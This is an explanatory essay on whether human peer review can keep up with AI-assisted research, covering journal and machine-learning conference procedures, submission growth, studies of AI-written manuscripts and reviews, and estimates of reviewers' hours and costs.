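# The capacity and reliability of human peer review, and whether it can keep up with AI-assisted research

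## How peer review works and what it is asked to verify

In peer review, experts examine research by others in their field, usually before a journal or conference publishes it. These experts, called reviewers or referees, read the manuscript, write a report on it and advise an editor whether to accept it. Most are unpaid. The editor makes the decision. If the paper is published, it carries the label "peer-reviewed", which people outside the field tend to take as a sign that someone competent has checked the work.

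AI systems have made manuscripts much quicker to produce. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026), which presents an economic model of peer review, notes that major publishers already report submissions growing by around 20 percent or more a year. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (Ma, 2026) argues that the effort needed to check a paper has not fallen to a comparable degree. Whether reviewers can keep up depends on what they do with each manuscript and how long it takes them.

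### The path through a journal

An author uploads a manuscript to the journal's website. Staff check matters such as ethics and conflicts of interest, and an editor reads the paper to decide whether to send it to outside experts. Editors at the Nature Portfolio journals reject a paper at this point if its claims lack robust enough support, according to the publisher's guide *Lifting the curtain on editorial decisions*. An editor can make such a desk rejection without taking up any reviewer's time.

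If the paper is not rejected at this stage, the editor invites reviewers. Some decline, so the editor may have to write to several people to get one report. Nature Portfolio editors typically want two or three reviewers and choose them to cover different aspects of the paper. Minimums vary even within one publisher. According to its editors' guide, *Manuscript evaluation*, the nonprofit publisher PLOS requires one outside reviewer and prefers two at its broad-scope journal *PLOS ONE*. At *PLOS Computational Biology*, it requires two and prefers three. Most *PLOS ONE* submissions get two, according to the journal's *Editorial and Peer Review Process*, but a peer-reviewed paper there may have had only one outside reviewer.

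The editor weighs the reviewers' reports and accepts the paper, rejects it or asks for changes. If the editor asks for changes, the author revises the manuscript and answers the reviewers' points, and the editor may send the new version back to the same reviewers.

After a rejection, the author can try another journal, where a new editor usually recruits new reviewers who haven't seen the earlier reports. Some publishers avoid this duplication by passing the rejected manuscript and its reviews to another of their own journals. *The changing forms and expectations of peer review* (Horbach and Halffman, 2018) reports that this "cascading" review became standard practice at the *BMJ* group of medical journals in 2010. Otherwise, several sets of reviewers may assess the same paper.

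### The path through a machine-learning conference

Machine-learning researchers publish much of their work at conferences, which review full papers and follow a fixed calendar. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the largest, set a paper deadline of September 16, 2026, for its 2027 meeting and scheduled the release of reviews for October 29. Authors then had until November 11 to reply in public and revise their papers. Reviewers and area chairs, who do the work of editors, had three more weeks to confer in private before decisions on December 9.

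Conference reviewers join a pool in advance, look through abstracts and bid on the papers they would like to review. The organizers then assign the papers. ICLR gave reviewers about three weeks to write their reports for its 2026 meeting. Senior area chairs oversee the area chairs and help to chase late reviewers, find emergency replacements and keep decisions consistent across area chairs, according to ICLR's guide for them.

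A journal editor who cannot find the right reviewer can wait a month and ask someone else, but conference organizers receive thousands of papers on the same day and have to find reviewers for all of them from the pool they have. They also limit what reviewers must read. The main text of an ICLR 2027 submission could run to nine pages, with an appendix of any length that reviewers could ignore. A rejected paper may go to the next conference, revised or not.

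### How recent all this is

The historian Melinda Baldwin has shown that universal refereeing is much younger than scientific journals. No referee system existed before the nineteenth century. In the 1840s and 1850s, referees mainly warned editors of anything embarrassing, and editors did not necessarily expect them to judge whether the findings were true (Baldwin, *Peer Review*, 2020). *Nature* adopted systematic outside refereeing only in 1973, Baldwin told The Scholarly Kitchen in *The Rise of Peer Review* (2018).

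Journals turned to outside review partly to cope with too many submissions. In the 1950s, editorial board members at *Science* complained about having to referee hundreds of technical papers themselves, and agreed to send papers out. The belief that science needs peer review to be legitimate came from American politics. In 1975, when members of Congress attacked National Science Foundation grants, scientists defended peer review as indispensable. Editors elsewhere were less convinced. As late as 1989, *The Lancet*, a British medical journal, complained that in the United States "far too much is being asked of peer review".

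### The jobs that review does

People still disagree about what peer review is for. Severin and Chataway (2021), in *Purposes of peer review*, ran focus groups with researchers, editors and publishers and identified eight purposes that participants expected review to serve. Early- and mid-career researchers valued feedback and the social side of review. Senior researchers and editors wanted a technical assessment and help with decisions, while publishers wanted review to check whether a paper suited the journal and to accredit it.

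For the question of capacity, four jobs matter most: selecting papers for attention, verifying claims, improving manuscripts and certifying work to outsiders.

The program chairs of ICLR 2027 put selection first. Their post explaining the conference's new submission rules says that machine learning produces far too much research for any individual to assess, so the field needs some procedure for deciding which findings deserve broad attention. Researchers have rated improvement most highly. In a survey that Ware (2008) reported, 90 percent said review is effective mainly in improving published papers. Certification serves people who cannot judge the work themselves, such as officials and investors. It also serves committees that must award jobs and grants years before anyone knows a paper's influence.

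The ICLR chairs do not list verification as a separate reason for review, and mention it only when they describe how reviewers judge a paper. Yet certification depends heavily on verification, since an outsider who trusts the label assumes that somebody looked for mistakes. Horbach and Halffman describe an unresolved dispute between scholars who count protecting the integrity of published work among review's core duties and others who reply that review was not designed for that. One argument for the second view, in Responsible Journals' *Expectations of peer review*, is that reviewers were not present during the research and cannot thoroughly check experimental results even with the raw data.

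A reviewer can do one of these jobs well and another badly. For example, someone who knows a field can see at once that a result would be important if true, and suggest a clearer way to present it, without finding out whether it is true.

### Correctness and significance

The ICLR chairs separate two judgments that a single accept-or-reject decision combines. Correctness is whether the paper gives convincing evidence for its main claims, and significance is whether the finding is new, unexpected and important. The chairs call correctness mostly objective, though verifying it can take a huge amount of work. They call significance entirely subjective, a matter of a research community's shared taste in problems and solutions.

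Ma makes a similar distinction and explains why one kind of judgment takes more work than the other. An expert can often form a first opinion of a paper's novelty and significance from the abstract and a figure. Checking its validity means identifying each central claim, finding the evidence for it, working out the unstated assumptions, and judging whether the evidence supports the claim. Every reviewer has to reconstruct that reasoning from the prose.

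The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), another large machine-learning conference, asks reviewers to rate soundness and significance separately, each on a four-point scale. In its 2026 instructions, ICML tells reviewers that determining whether a paper supports its claims is often the most time-consuming part of reviewing. The review form also has a five-point confidence scale, on which a 3 means that the reviewer is "fairly confident" but did not carefully check the mathematics or other details. A paper can therefore receive a complete review from someone who skipped much of the verification.

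Some journals ask reviewers to assess only correctness. According to its *Guidelines for Reviewers*, *PLOS ONE* uses review to decide whether a paper is technically rigorous and ethically sound, regardless of its importance. Reviewers therefore skip the more subjective judgment of importance, but they still have to do the laborious work of checking the research. Horbach and Halffman report that by 2014 the journal was using more than 70,000 reviewers and its average review time had risen drastically since its launch in 2006.

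When reviewers judge a paper correct, they usually mean that its evidence supports its claims. They trust that the experiment ran as described. Checking further means rerunning the code, working through a proof line by line or repeating the experiment, each of which can take far longer than reading the paper.

### Load, capacity and reliability

The work that submissions create in a given period, the review load, follows from a simple identity:

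*review load = submissions × reviews per submission × hours per review*

Submissions here means manuscripts received, so a paper counts again each time its author sends it somewhere new. Suppose two journals each obtain two reports on a paper and reject it. A third journal obtains two reports, asks for changes, has both reviewers read the revision and publishes the paper. That one published paper accounts for three submissions and eight readings by reviewers. Desk rejections lower the average number of reviews per submission. The identity leaves out the time of editors and area chairs, which is also limited.

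For its 2026 conference, ICLR received 19,525 valid submissions, and 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, or about 3.9 per submission and 4.2 per reviewer. The conference accepted 5,355 papers, roughly one for every 14 reviews written. If each review took five hours, an assumption made only for illustration, reviewing would have taken about 380,000 hours in total, or 21 hours per reviewer.

Review capacity is the amount of reviewing that qualified people can do in a given period. It depends on how many people have the expertise, how many of them agree to review and how much time each one gives. The ICLR chairs point out that expertise is the hardest of these to find in a fast-growing field. Researchers at the start of their careers may not yet be able to spot common mistakes in experimental design. A field of stable size should eventually have enough qualified reviewers for its papers,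 but one with many more newcomers than experts may not.

Reliable peer review is both consistent and accurate. It is consistent if a different set of reviewers would have reached the same judgment, and accurate if sound work passes and reviewers catch serious errors. Bergstrom and Gross (2025), in *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review*, model a review score as the paper's true quality plus random error. If quality has a variance of 1 across papers and the error has a variance of σ², the scores of two independent reviewers correlate at 1/(1 + σ²). Their illustrations use σ = 1 and σ = 2, which correspond to correlations of 0.5 and 0.2. High agreement does not guarantee accuracy, because two reviewers who both skip the appendix may agree perfectly and both miss an error in it.

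### When review becomes a bottleneck

Peer review becomes a bottleneck when checking submissions as thoroughly as they need would take more time than qualified reviewers have. From then on, the number of trusted results can grow no faster than the capacity to review them, however many papers people write. If reviewers have *C* hours and each submission needs *r* reviews of *h* hours, they can properly examine at most *C*/(*r* × *h*) submissions. With 150,000 hours available and three five-hour reviews per submission, they can examine at most 10,000, even if authors send in 20,000.

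Peer review may not visibly break down at that point. Editors can reject more papers unread, let a queue build up, ask for fewer reports or recruit less qualified people. Reviewers can also spend seven and a half hours on a paper that needs fifteen. This shortened reviewing is the hardest change to see from outside, because every paper still gets its full set of reviews.

Achim is more pessimistic, concluding that the amount of verified knowledge can fall. In his model, the editor cannot see the quality of research directly and relies partly on its scope, because ambitious projects used to be hard for weaker researchers to imitate. When research becomes easier to produce, scope becomes a weaker signal of quality. The editor can demand still broader projects, which take more reviewer time to check, or accept being less able to tell strong work from weak. Either way, an hour of reviewing establishes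 less, and reviewers offer fewer hours because in the model they volunteer according to how much their time is likely to contribute. The result depends heavily on quality being hidden. If the editor can observe it, the same technical progress leaves capacity and verified knowledge at least as high as before.

Scientists can trust a result before a journal has reviewed it, because they read preprints (papers posted online before review) and test the ones they need. *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* (2026) describes how one researcher checks a key step in a proof, another runs the code, and a reading group finds an unfair comparison. These checks verify the work, but their results stay scattered across private notes and social media, so later readers have to repeat them. They also take time from many of the same experts who review for journals. *Accelerating Scientific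 Research with Gemini* (2026), a collection of case studies in AI-assisted research, predicts that the bottleneck of science will move from generating ideas to verifying them, and concludes that AI tools must take on part of the evaluation. In terms of the identity, that would help to the extent that it cut the human hours each review needs without making the verdicts less accurate.

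## How many papers are submitted and why the number is rising

No organization counts every manuscript submitted to journals, but the large publishers report their own totals, which have risen steeply. Elsevier received about 3.5 million submissions in 2024 and more than 4.2 million in 2025, an increase of about 20 percent, according to company reports that Achim cites. Springer Nature reported that its submissions grew by more than 30 percent in 2025, to 3.1 million.

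Submissions are now growing faster than the scientific literature did over much of the twentieth century. Achim cites an estimate by Larsen and von Ins that the number of scientific publications rose by about 4 to 6 percent a year in that period. A total growing at 5 percent a year doubles in about 14 years, while one growing at 20 percent doubles in less than four. The comparison is loose because the older estimate covers published papers and the publishers count submitted manuscripts, many of which they reject.

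The publishers' totals also count a rejected paper again when its author sends it to another journal. arXiv, a free server where researchers post preprints, comes closer to counting each paper once, because a paper normally keeps a single entry there no matter how many journals reject it. Submissions to arXiv grew 14.3 percent, from 248,823 in 2024 to 284,486 in 2025. The publishers' totals may have grown faster partly because of repeat submissions, and partly because arXiv mainly serves physics, mathematics and computer science. Despite its slower growth, arXiv has since capped how many papers one person may submit, as Jones reported in *How can research platforms deal with the ‘slop’ deluge?* (2026).

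More recent figures come from ScholarOne, a system that many journals use to receive and handle manuscripts. Josh Dahl, who runs it, reported that its journals received 33 percent more submissions in the first quarter of 2026 than in the same quarter of 2025. The year before, growth had been 17 percent. Submissions grew fastest at the smallest journals. They rose 81 percent at journals that had received fewer than 15 a quarter in 2025, and 20 percent at those that had received more than 1,500.

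Dahl thinks this pattern could reflect low-effort, AI-assisted papers aimed at the journals least able to screen them, but notes that legitimate growth could produce it too. The way journals were grouped by size could also contribute, because a journal that had an unusually poor quarter in 2025 would land in the smallest group and then appear to grow quickly when it recovered. New journals also start out in that group. For a typical small journal, an 81 percent rise means at most about a dozen extra manuscripts a quarter, compared with 300 or more at a large one. A dozen can still be a lot for the part-time editors and volunteers who run many small journals.

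Editors are absorbing some of the growth themselves by rejecting more papers without sending them to reviewers. According to Dahl's figures, these desk rejections rose by 72 percent between 2022 and 2025, while all decisions on submissions rose by 43 percent. Editors issued 1.69 desk rejections for every acceptance in 2022 and 2.49 in 2025. The number of papers sent to reviewers therefore grew by less than 43 percent, so reviewers' work probably grew more slowly than submissions did.

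### Machine-learning conferences

Submissions have grown even faster at machine-learning conferences. NeurIPS, one of the largest, received 9,467 submissions in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). In 2026 it received 30,709, according to *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026). That is 42 percent more than the year before and more than three times the 9,122 of 2021. The 2026 figure counts only main-track submissions, and excludes papers that the organizers ruled invalid and those submitted to separate tracks, such as one for datasets and benchmarks.

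The table below gives figures for the most recent complete round at four large conferences. The ICML figures come from RIKEN AIP (2026), and those for AAAI, a general AI conference, come from RIKEN AIP (2025). RIKEN AIP is a Japanese research center that publishes such statistics alongside news of its own accepted papers.

| Conference | Submissions | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
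| AAAI-26 (main technical track) | 23,680 | 4,167 | 17.6% |
| ICLR 2026 | 19,525 | 5,355 | 27.4% |
| ICML 2026 | 23,918 | 6,352 | 26.6% |
| NeurIPS 2026 (main track) | 30,709 | 7,900 | 25.7% |

Submissions to ICLR rose by 68 percent in one year, from 11,603 for the 2025 meeting to 19,525 for the 2026 meeting, according to ICLR (2026). Authors withdrew 5,042 of the 19,525 papers, just over a quarter, and the organizers desk-rejected 779, some because they cited publications that do not exist. Language models often invent such references. ICLR used software to flag suspect references, but it raised many false alarms, so at least three people looked at each flagged paper.

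Submissions to ICLR then roughly tripled, from 19,525 for the 2026 conference to about 60,000 for 2027, according to unofficial counts. The computer scientist Djoerd Hiemstra (2026) gave the figure of 60,000 in an October post, and Arbuzov and colleagues cite a report in *Nature* that the total looked set to exceed 60,000. Hiemstra attached a statement by another researcher, Denny Zhou, that ICLR 2027 had received more submissions than all the previous years combined. Zhou's table ends with 55,972 for 2026. That is far more than the conference received that year, so it appears to be the running total since 2013, which would put the 2027 number above 55,972. The official 2026 figure counts only valid submissions, so the increase may turn out somewhat smaller once the organizers have removed incomplete and badly formatted papers.

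### Growth that began before ChatGPT

The scientific literature was already growing quickly when OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. In *The strain on scientific publishing* (2024), Hanson and colleagues found that Scopus and Web of Science, two large indexes of scientific articles, held about 47 percent more articles for 2022 than for 2016, which is growth of between 6 and 7 percent a year. The number of working scientists grew much less, if at all, so each scientist was on average producing more papers and had more to review.

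Hanson and colleagues trace part of this growth to special issues, which are themed collections of papers, usually organized by guest editors. Some publishers ran many more of these issues and handled the papers faster, so researchers who needed publications had more places to submit and waited less for a decision.

Many researchers need publications because universities and funders reward them for the number they have. Lamar Pierce, who edits the management journal *Organization Science*, says in WashU's *Analysis reveals AI's impact on research, journals* that judging the quality of someone's research is subjective and takes far longer than counting their papers. Many public universities therefore promote people by publication counts to guard against bias. Pierce does not blame junior researchers for responding to this incentive. A researcher who writes two ordinary papers instead of one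 good one may be acting sensibly, even though reviewers then have twice as many manuscripts to read.

The number of machine learning researchers has grown fast. The program chairs of ICLR 2027 write that much of the rise in submissions came before AI tools were good enough to contribute substantively to research. They attribute much of the more recent rise to papers with no author qualified to serve as a reviewer. ICLR found that about 20 percent of its 2026 submissions had no author on the reviewing committee. About 15 percent of those papers had a single author, and about 40 percent had authors who had submitted several such papers. The organizers desk-rejected a quarter of these papers and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with an author on the committee.

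These papers explain at most about half of the growth. Twenty percent of 19,525 is about 3,900 papers, while ICLR's total rose by 7,922 between 2025 and 2026, and some papers of this kind may already have been submitted the year before. The chairs expected the share to be much higher for 2027.

Resubmission raises the totals without anyone writing a new paper. The four conferences in the table received almost 98,000 submissions and accepted about 24,000. Authors could revise the remaining 74,000 or so and send them to the next deadline, and an unknown number of the 98,000 were already resubmissions. If every author kept resubmitting until a paper got in, and each attempt had the same chance of success, the average number of submissions per paper would be one divided by the acceptance rate. ICLR's acceptance rate fell from 31.9 percent for 2025 to 27.4 percent for 2026, which would raise that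 average from about 3.1 to 3.6. Submissions would then eventually rise by 16 percent with no increase in research. Real authors give up on some papers and improve others, so this calculation only illustrates how large the effect could be.

### What happens to output when authors adopt AI

All of these pressures existed before language models, but AI has made it easier to act on them. The ICLR chairs write that AI systems can now produce something resembling a research paper for a user who does not know the related work and cannot check the main claims. They add that established researchers as well as newcomers feel pressure to use the tools to publish more. Dahl compares having AI draft a manuscript with buying one from a paper mill, a business that sells fraudulent papers. The buyer has to find a seller, pay and knowingly do something wrong, whereas the AI user can easily think of the drafting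 as help with the writing.

Kusumegi and colleagues published the broadest attempt to measure language models' effect on output in *Science* in December 2025. They studied preprints posted up to June 2024 on arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mainly social science). They used the text of abstracts to infer when an author had started using a language model, and compared how many papers adopters and non-adopters posted. According to Achim's summary, adopters' output rose by 24 to 89 percent, depending on the field and the kind of researcher.

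An increase of that size would matter a great deal for peer review, but the comparison doesn't rule out other explanations. Researchers did not adopt AI at random: someone with three finished projects to write up has more reason to try a writing tool than someone with none, and would post more papers in the following months even without it. The estimates also measure the increase per adopter, not across science as a whole. If half of all authors adopted AI and each then wrote 36 percent more, a figure that Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues quote from the study, total output would rise by 18 percent. However, the data stop in mid-2024, and the tools have since become far better at doing research as well as writing.

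Kusumegi and colleagues also found that papers with more sophisticated writing were more likely to be published later if they were written without AI, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. An editor who takes polished writing as evidence of care will now be misled more often, and may have to read further into a manuscript before deciding whether to send it to reviewers.

This result is also a correlation, so it does not show that polishing a sound paper with AI makes it worse. A more likely explanation is that elaborate prose used to take skill and time, which careful researchers were more willing to put in, and now takes almost none of either.

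### Evidence from one journal's submissions

Preprints don't show what researchers submit to journals. Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) could study submissions directly because they form the AI task force of *Organization Science*. For *More Versus Better*, they analyzed all 6,957 first-round submissions to the journal between January 2021 and February 2026, along with 10,389 reviews. They ran each abstract through Pangram, a program that estimates how much of a text AI wrote. As a check, they used abstracts from the two years before ChatGPT, and Pangram classified nearly all of them as human-written.

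The journal received 42 percent more submissions between January 2024 and November 2025 than between January 2022 and November 2023. The COVID-19 pandemic had produced a rise of about 20 percent. The earlier window includes the first year after ChatGPT's release, so if AI had already raised submissions in 2023, the 42 percent figure understates the change since the release.

Gartenberg and colleagues conclude that the increase is primarily due to AI. Their main evidence is that submissions with little or no AI writing fell, while those with more AI writing rose by enough to offset the fall and account for the whole 42 percent increase. But the data would look the same if submissions had been going to grow by 42 percent anyway, because of the journal's reputation or a larger number of business scholars, and many authors had also started drafting with AI. The timing makes AI a likely cause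 of much of the rise, but the breakdown doesn't show how many of the papers would have been submitted without it.

The study gives better evidence of how much work these papers create for reviewers. The next table shows what happened to submissions after ChatGPT's release, grouped by how much AI writing Pangram detected in their abstracts.

| AI score of abstract | Submissions | Desk-rejected | Sent to reviewers | Invited to revise |
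|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 1,550 | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 471 | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 310 | 5.6% |
| Above 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 144 | 3.2% |

Papers in the top band made up 10 percent of submissions but only 6 percent of the papers that went to reviewers. Editors stopped most of the rest before review, probably without knowing that AI had written them. Much of the extra work at this journal therefore fell on editors. Moderate use of AI did not visibly hurt a paper's chances. Papers in the 15–30 percent band did slightly better than those in the lowest band, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

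The heavily AI-written papers were also harder to read. The average abstract's score on Flesch Reading Ease, a formula based on word and sentence length, was 1.28 standard deviations lower in January 2026 than in January 2021. Gartenberg and colleagues treat this as a decline in writing quality, though the formula measures only how easy a text is to read. The AI-written abstracts did better on some other measures, with less hedging and more specific detail.

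When Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same author, some with a lot of AI writing and some with little, the link between AI and rejection was no longer statistically significant. The higher rejection rate for papers with a lot of AI writing may therefore reflect which authors rely heavily on AI more than how AI affects a given author's work. AI also didn't visibly help the authors who might have gained most from it. Teams based entirely in countries where English is not the main language had a desk-rejection rate about 32 percentage points higher than other teams, after adjustment for readability and AI use, and the gap was no smaller at higher AI scores.

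Pangram's errors are unlikely to explain these patterns. In an independent test that Gartenberg and colleagues cite, it flagged fewer than one in a thousand human-written texts as AI and missed up to 3.8 percent of AI-written ones. A larger limitation is that it examines only prose. A paper written by hand would score close to zero even if AI had run the entire analysis, so the study probably understates how much AI contributed to these submissions.

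Reviewers also use the same tools. More than 30 percent of the journal's recent reviews show some AI writing, according to WashU's account of the study. Gartenberg and colleagues found that heavily AI-written reviews were harder to read than human reviews and discussed theory more and data less. They measured content by counting words such as "mechanism" or "sample", which cannot show whether a review was right. Still, a review that discusses the data less is less likely to help an editor judge whether the evidence is sound.

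Gartenberg and colleagues also tested whether pressure to publish drives the use of AI. In 2005, the University of Texas at Dallas began ranking business schools by their publications in a fixed list of journals, now 24, including *Organization Science*. Some schools responded by publishing much more in those journals. The task force matched 48 of these schools with 48 others that had similar publication records before 2005 but had responded less. After ChatGPT's release, submissions to *Organization Science* rose more at the schools that had responded to the ranking. The difference appeared in total submissions and in every band above 15 percent AI. Results were similar without schools in mainland China and Hong Kong, where research has been growing especially fast.

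The task force classified the schools using data from before ChatGPT existed, so AI cannot have affected how they were grouped. But schools that published more after 2005 may also have hired more researchers, and a growing school would submit more papers whatever its incentives. Gartenberg and colleagues call their measure of incentives noisy and say the question needs more rigorous work. If they are right about incentives, AI will increase submissions most from places that already reward researchers for quantity.

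## Who does the reviewing, what it costs and how hard reviewers are to find

*A billion-dollar donation* (Aczel, Szaszi and Holcombe, 2021) estimates that reviewers spent about 131 million hours on journal manuscripts in 2020. Publishers do not record how long their reviewers work, so the estimate is based on publication counts, surveys and some admitted guesses.

### Rebuilding the estimate

Dimensions, a database that covers about 87,000 journals, listed 4,701,988 articles for 2020. Reviewers also read papers that journals then rejected, but nobody counts those. To estimate their number, Aczel and colleagues assumed that out of every 100 submissions, editors reject 45 without review, accept 30 after review and reject the other 25. Journals would then accept 30 of every 55 papers they review, or about 55 percent, and the articles published in 2020 would imply another 3,847,081 that were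 reviewed and rejected.

They assumed three reviews for an accepted paper, two in the first round and one in the second, and two reviews for a rejected one:

*4,701,988 × 3 + 3,847,081 × 2 = 21,800,126 reviews*

At six hours per review, 21.8 million reviews take 130.8 million hours. The six-hour figure comes from a 2009 survey of reviewers. Two other surveys gave figures of 5 and 8.5 hours, and all three relied on reviewers' memory of how long they had spent.

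Aczel and colleagues convert the total into almost 15,000 years, but these are calendar years of 8,760 hours, which include nights and weekends. *The Global Burden of Journal Peer Review in the Biomedical Literature* (Kovanis, Porcher and colleagues, 2016) puts a full-time researcher's working year at 1,885 hours. By that measure, reviewing took about 69,000 working years in 2020.

To estimate the cost of reviewers' time, Aczel and colleagues calculated an hourly wage for each country by averaging the salaries of a postdoctoral researcher and a full professor and dividing by annual working hours. They assumed that each country's share of the world's reviews equalled its share of articles.

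| Country | Hourly wage | Reviews | Hours | Value of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $69.25 | 3.6 million | 21.8 million | $1.51 billion |
| China | $33.26 | 3.1 million | 18.9 million | $627 million |
| United Kingdom | $57.21 | 1.1 million | 6.8 million | $391 million |

The Chinese figure is the least reliable. It is based on a postdoc salary of $68,174 in China, higher than the $65,000 used for the United States, and Aczel and colleagues suspect that the salary data are wrong. Countries also do not review in proportion to what they publish. According to *Global State of Peer Review* (2018), a report from Publons, a service where researchers log their reviews, the United States produced 32.9 percent of reviews and 25.4 percent of articles, while China produced 8.8 percent of reviews and 13.8 percent of articles. Adjusting for those ratios would raise the American total to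 about $2 billion and cut the Chinese total to about $400 million.

LeBlanc, Barnes and colleagues (2023), in *Scientific sinkhole*, put the worldwide cost of peer review at $6 billion. They took the 130.8 million hours reported by Aczel and colleagues, who gave no worldwide dollar total, and multiplied them by $46.20, the hourly equivalent of the median income of the reviewers they surveyed. That wage is probably too high for the world as a whole, because four-fifths of those reviewers lived in Canada, Australia, the United States or the United Kingdom.

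### The inputs that matter most

The whole calculation reduces to a short formula. If journals publish *N* papers, a review takes *h* hours and journals accept a share *a* of the papers they review, then

*hours = N × h × (1 + 2/a)*

The term in brackets is the number of reviews behind each published paper, which is 4.6 when *a* is 55 percent. The 55 percent comes from Publons, which described it as an estimate based on general knowledge of the industry, not specific data. Aczel and colleagues found it consistent with other figures, but they had to guess some of those too. If journals accept only 40 percent of the papers they review, each published paper needs six reviews.

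The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change to the 2020 estimate | Reviews | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.8 million | 131 million |
| 5 hours per review | 21.8 million | 109 million |
| 8.5 hours per review | 21.8 million | 185 million |
| 4 hours for a first review, 2 for a second | 21.8 million | 78 million |
| Journals accept 40% of reviewed papers | 28.2 million | 169 million |
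| Only articles in the Scopus index | 11.7 million | 70 million |

The figures of four hours for a first review and two for a re-review come from LeBlanc and colleagues, who asked reviewers about each separately. Separating them makes sense because a reviewer who already knows the paper needs less time for the revision. But the team recruited respondents mainly through social media, and only 308 gave usable answers.

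The choice of database affects the estimate almost as much. Scopus listed 2.5 million articles for 2020, little more than half the number in Dimensions. Aczel and colleagues say their total is probably an underestimate because even Dimensions misses some journals. But Dimensions is broad, and the total could be too high if some of its journals send few papers to outside reviewers. Using the Scopus count with the shorter review times gives 42 million hours, while the Dimensions count with the longest review time and the lower acceptance rate gives 240 million.

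Kovanis and colleagues estimated that biomedical reviewing alone took 63.4 million hours in 2015, for 1.1 million published articles. That is about 58 hours per article, twice the 28 hours that Aczel and colleagues' figures imply. In the Kovanis model, a paper may go to several journals, a fifth of manuscripts are never published, and 90 percent of reviewed submissions go through a second round. The 90 percent is probably too high, because it also covers rejected submissions, many of which get only one round.

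The formula Kovanis and colleagues give for counting submissions also appears to contain a mistake. In their worked example, 5 percent of 1,000 manuscripts go to one journal, 10 percent go to two and 85 percent go to three. The total should be 50 + 200 + 2,550 = 2,800 submissions, but the formula gives 5,450 because it counts later attempts more than once. If they used the same formula for their results, the true biomedical load was lighter than they reported.

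If the number of articles rose by 6 percent a year after 2020, close to the rate that Hanson and colleagues found for 2016 to 2022, reviewers wrote about 29 million reviews in 2025 and spent 175 million hours on them. That is 93,000 working years, worth about $8 billion at the wage LeBlanc and colleagues used. If the amount of reviewing instead grew by 17 percent in 2025, as submissions to ScholarOne journals did, reviewers spent 193 million hours on it. The lower figure is more plausible, because Dahl's data show that editors are rejecting a growing share of papers without review.

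Some reviewing repeats what other reviewers have already done. Aczel and colleagues calculate that journals would save 28 million hours a year if they passed on enough reports to spare each published paper one review. They describe this as a saving from a total of 85 million hours, which conflicts with their own result of 131 million. The saving is a little over a fifth of the larger total.

### A small share of researchers does most of the work

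About 10 percent of the reviewers on Publons had written about half of the reviews recorded there. Publons reviewers signed up to log their reviews, so the figure leaves out researchers who never review. Kovanis and colleagues, who studied biomedicine, included those researchers and found that the most active 20 percent wrote between 69 and 94 percent of reviews. The range is wide because the share depends on who counts as a potential reviewer. If every co-author counts, the pool contains many people who review nothing.

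In the same study, 70 to 90 percent of researchers spent 1 percent or less of their research time on reviewing. Among those who did review, the busiest 5 percent spent at least 13 percent of their research time on it, or about 245 hours (six working weeks) a year for a full-time researcher. This group supplied 30 percent of all reviewing hours.

Some researchers also use much more peer review than they contribute. Petchey, Fox and Haddon (2014), in *Imbalance in Individual Researcher's Peer Review Activities*, compared the reviews that people wrote for four ecology journals with the reviews that their own submissions required. Depending on the assumptions, 20 to 52 percent of researchers contributed less than half of what they used, and 12 to 44 percent contributed more than twice as much as they used. Those who contributed less than they used may have been reviewing for other journals.

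Reviewing is also shared unevenly across countries. Publons compared 11 "established" research countries, mostly in Europe and North America, with nine "emerging" ones, including China, India and Brazil. Between 2013 and 2017, researchers in the established group wrote 1.95 reviews for each paper they submitted, compared with 0.66 in the emerging group.

Reviewers in the emerging countries accepted 57 percent of their invitations, compared with 50 percent in the established ones, so reluctance does not explain the gap. They received fewer invitations, at least partly because 96 percent of editors on Publons worked in established countries and editors tended to choose reviewers from their own country. Editor and reviewer came from the same country in 38 percent of reviews, compared with the 14 percent expected if editors had chosen in proportion to each country's share of reviewing. Editors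 may also have doubted the quality of reviews from the emerging countries. These averaged 250 words, compared with 528 for reviews from the established countries, though many of the shorter reviews came from people writing in a second language.

Reviewing has begun to shift toward Asia from Western Europe and North America, which used to supply most reviews. Between 2018 and 2024, the amount of reviewing on ScholarOne rose by 93 percent in South Asia, 80 percent in Southeast Asia and 63 percent in East Asia, according to Silverchair's *The Future of Peer Review Report* (2025). It fell by 1.5 percent in Western Europe and 5.7 percent in North America.

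There is less evidence on career stage. Aczel and colleagues argue that editors ask too many senior researchers to review, who appear more often in literature searches and whom editors are more likely to know. Of the people Publons surveyed, 41 percent received their first request after an editor noticed them as the corresponding author of a paper, while only 16 percent started by reviewing with or for a supervisor. But LeBlanc and colleagues found that the number of papers people reviewed differed little by age. Reviewers in their forties were the most active, with a median of 6.5 papers a year, compared with 6 for the whole sample.

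### More invitations for each review

Finding reviewers takes editors more and more effort. Publons found in ScholarOne data that editors sent an average of 1.9 invitations for every completed review in 2013 and 2.4 in 2017, and projected that they would need 3.6 by 2025. Silverchair (2026) reports a larger increase, from 2.3 invitations to secure one review in 2018 to 4.5 now.

Over the same period, the share of invitations that reviewers accepted fell from 43 percent to 22 percent. NISO's *New Report Highlights Trends and Challenges in Peer Review* (2026), a summary by an American standards organization, dates the 22 percent to 2024, probably by mistake. Silverchair and American Nurse's *The Writing Mind*, a column by a journal editor, both say that acceptance fell by nearly half between 2018 and 2025, and the report's eight years of data would run from 2018 through 2025. These percentages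 restate the earlier invitation figures, since 1 divided by 0.22 is about 4.5. The 4.5 therefore counts invitations per acceptance. A completed review takes slightly more invitations, because some people accept and never deliver.

Editors also lose time waiting for people who decline or never answer. According to Silverchair, these waits add up to 407 days for every 100 invitations, or about five days for each of the 78 people who don't accept. An editor who invited one person at a time would lose about 18 days this way for each reviewer found.

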